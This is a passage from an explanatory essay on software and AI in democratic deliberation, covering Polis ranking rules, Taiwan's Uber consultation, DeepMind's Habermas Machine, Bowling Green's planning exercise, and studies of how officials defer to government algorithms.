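| X | 95% | 5% | 86% | 0.06 | 5% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 70% |
| Z | 85% | 60% | 82.5% | 0.51 | 60% |

Majority rule ranks X first. Polis ranks Z first, just ahead of Y. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least, which puts Y first. The votes are the same in all three cases, so whoever chooses the rule determines which statement wins.

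Choosing a rule means choosing how much power a small group should have. If X is the statement that the town should stop teaching in the minority's language, Polis protects the minority by giving X a low score. If X is the statement that the factory where the 100 people work should stop polluting the river, the same formula protects the polluters. The program cannot distinguish these cases because it has only the votes.

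Organisers could also look for a set of statements that represents the participants, instead of statements everyone accepts. One standard for this is justified representation, which comes from the theory of elections. If organisers select 10 statements for 1,000 people, then in any group of 100 who all support the same statement, at least one person must support something in the selection. The other 99 may still support none of the selected statements, so there are stricter versions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several selection rules on data from Remesh, a platform similar to Polis, and finds that none is best by every democratic standard. vTaiwan's page *UberX 自用車載客* applies different rules to the Uber comments, and each rule highlights different views.

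### What the organisers decided

Polis left many decisions to the people running the Uber consultation. They asked a yes-or-no question, which Moats and Tseng think made two opposing camps more likely. They could instead have asked how the government should regulate Uber, if at all. Moderators also removed or reworded comments they found unclear, repetitive or too long. After they removed about half the comments and Polis dropped people who had voted fewer than seven times, 98 comments and 1,238 participants remained.

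The map simplified opinions further. Its two dimensions captured about 28% of the variation in the votes, so it left out most of the differences between participants. Polis divided people into four groups on the first day of official voting and into two by the third. Moats and Tseng found that many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, while many in the other group wanted stricter insurance rules. Comments became more clearly for or against Uber soon after Polis settled on two groups. The map may have encouraged people to take sides, or it may have reflected a split that was already developing.

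Agreement can also depend on vague wording. The groups disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners but agreed that taxi service could improve. Both wanted fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. Legislators had to decide what "fair regulation" required before they could write it into law, so they had to settle much of the disagreement themselves.

The participants weren't a representative sample of Taiwan either. Organisers invited drivers and advertised on Facebook to reach different regions and both sexes, but people chose whether to take part. A company or a taxi association could ask its supporters to join. Dividing people into groups reduces the advantage of numbers, since 500 extra Uber fans don't make the other group agree with them. But if enough supporters join to form their own group, they can lower the score of any statement they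 dislike.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis selects from statements people have written, while the Habermas Machine writes new ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought a decision is legitimate if people could accept it after free and equal discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, reports tests of the machine with 5,734 participants in Britain.

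Small groups discussed political questions in writing. Each person first gave an opinion. A language model then drafted several statements for the whole group, and another model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The software treated these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning draft. The participants criticised it, the language model revised it, and they judged the new version.

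In one experiment, another participant also wrote a statement for each group. People preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. The revised statements took account of critics' objections while still following the majority. Groups were less divided after the discussion. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

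The human mediators were not professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine is better than a trained one. A good mediator might also notice a participant's factual mistake, but the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. A group may also prefer a statement because it is well written. None of the groups had to live with what they agreed on, which probably made compromise easier.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025) describes a later use of a related system in harder conditions. Andrew Konya and colleagues worked with 138 peace activists during the war in Gaza, and the process produced joint statements that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported. The participants already wanted peace, however, and most Israelis and Palestinians might have rejected the same statements.

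Results for larger consultations are less encouraging. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested 18 language models on opinions from about 3,000 people and found, as Hafid and colleagues note, that the models' summaries under-represented minority views. This matters more when thousands of people take part, because someone whose objection is left out may never see the summary that goes to the minister. In a group of five, she would read the draft and could complain.

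### Bowling Green plans the next 25 years

In February and March 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis on a larger scale than Taiwan had for Uber. The county asked people what they wanted for the area around Bowling Green, its main city, over the next 25 years. Nearly 7,900 people took part, submitting almost 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes.

About one in twenty county residents took part. Reports put the turnout at about a tenth of Bowling Green's population, but the project covered the whole county, which has almost twice as many people. The turnout was far lower than in most elections, but many more people took part than would come to a public meeting. The average participant voted on about 130 ideas, only about 3% of the total.

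More than half of the ideas reportedly won at least 80% agreement. A popular one was to attract more medical specialists so that patients wouldn't have to travel to Nashville. The county gave the results to volunteer working groups to turn into recommendations for its long-term plan, but officials didn't have to adopt any of them.

People agreed widely partly because they could support every proposal without giving anything up. Suppose 85% of people want a new clinic, 85% want a new library and 85% want safer roads. Each project costs $5 million, and the county has only $5 million. Officials can't tell from the votes which project to choose. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at setting priorities and suggest other software for that, but elected officials would still have to disappoint some residents.

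Jigsaw, a company within Google, used its own language models to sort and summarise the ideas. Polis is open-source software that a county could run by itself, but few counties could build a language model. Neff (2025) points out in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity, and argues that AI concentrates power in such firms. Jigsaw had no obvious reason to favour one idea about Bowling Green's roads over another, but it would have a conflict of interest if a county asked its residents whether to let Google build a data centre.

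### Does democracy process preferences or form them?

In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders describe democracy as an information system that turns people's preferences into group decisions and carries out those decisions. On this view, Polis improves democracy by collecting more information than a ballot paper can. Schneier and Sanders also suggest that AI agents could one day vote on people's behalf by predicting their preferences.

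In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, Eubanks (2025) thinks this misunderstands what democracy does. "Preferences are formed in the process of governance, not just counted," she writes. People change their minds when they argue, bargain and live with the results, and some interests conflict no matter how much information everyone has. She adds that officials who carry out a policy also reshape it.

A vote predicted from someone's past opinions could miss how a discussion would change her mind. If Ruth has opposed every bus lane in her town, her AI agent would vote against the next one. But if she went to the meeting herself, she might hear a blind neighbour explain that he can't get to work without the bus, and vote in favour. The agent's vote would then be wrong, even though it had predicted her old opinion correctly. A defender could reply that Ruth, like most people, doesn't go to meetings,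 so without the agent her opinion would not count at all. But having an agent vote for her also makes it easier to skip the meetings where she might change her mind.

This objection is weaker against Polis and the Habermas Machine, because people changed what they said or thought while using them. Participants in Taiwan wrote new statements to win over the other group, and people in the British experiments often revised their views. But software that helps form people's preferences gives its designers more influence than software that only counts them. Showing people two camps instead of four, or a persuasive draft before they have thought the question through, could change what they want.

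People with conflicting interests can also support the same rule for different reasons, a point that Parent (2026) draws from the philosopher John Rawls in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*. In Taiwan, passengers could support insurance because they feared accidents, and taxi drivers because they wanted Uber to bear the same costs they did. Software can find such agreements even if the conflict remains.

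Parent accepts that democracy is both a way to make decisions and a negotiation about how to live together, and wants to keep generative AI out of the decisions. A language model's explanation of its answer may sound plausible without describing how the model reached it. Many people also trust the model too much because it writes fluently. Parent would instead use AI to help people contribute to a public record of claims, reasons and goals that anyone could check. The record would take far more work to maintain than a list of votes, and most people might never read it.

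### When advice becomes control

If officials almost never reject a program's advice, the program is in effect making their decisions. This nearly happened in Poland's job centres, which from 2014 used a program that scored unemployed people's answers to 24 questions and put each person in one of three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. Critics blamed staff's lack of time and fear of their supervisors. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

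If staff rarely changed the program's recommendations, that doesn't prove they were careless, because the program might usually have been right. If it made 6 mistakes in 1,000 cases and staff changed exactly those 6 recommendations, they caught every mistake. If it made 100 mistakes and they changed 6 recommendations, they missed at least 94. Someone has to know which recommendations were wrong to tell these cases apart.

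For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the program to show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could also consult the details of the call and the family's records, so they didn't depend entirely on the score.

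Officials may not trust algorithms more than they trust people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But the civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary, and they judged invented cases without the pressure of a real workload.

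Ben Green is more pessimistic about human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 of these policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. He warns that human approval can make a bad system look safe. Allegheny staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, which is evidence that people can catch some errors, but not that they catch all of them.

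A government could measure how much its officials defer to software by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows are wrong, counting how many the officials reject, and withdrawing the rest before they take effect. If officials catch 45 out of 50, they are probably making the decisions themselves, but if they catch only 3, requiring their signatures gives little protection against bad recommendations.

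Elected councillors who receive a summary of a public consultation are in a similar position. They can vote as they like, but they won't read 4,000 ideas, so whoever writes the summary largely decides which ideas they consider. Suppose 5% of the ideas come from tenants who fear eviction, and the summary omits those ideas. A councillor who also reads 60 ideas picked at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one from these tenants, and can then ask why it was left out.
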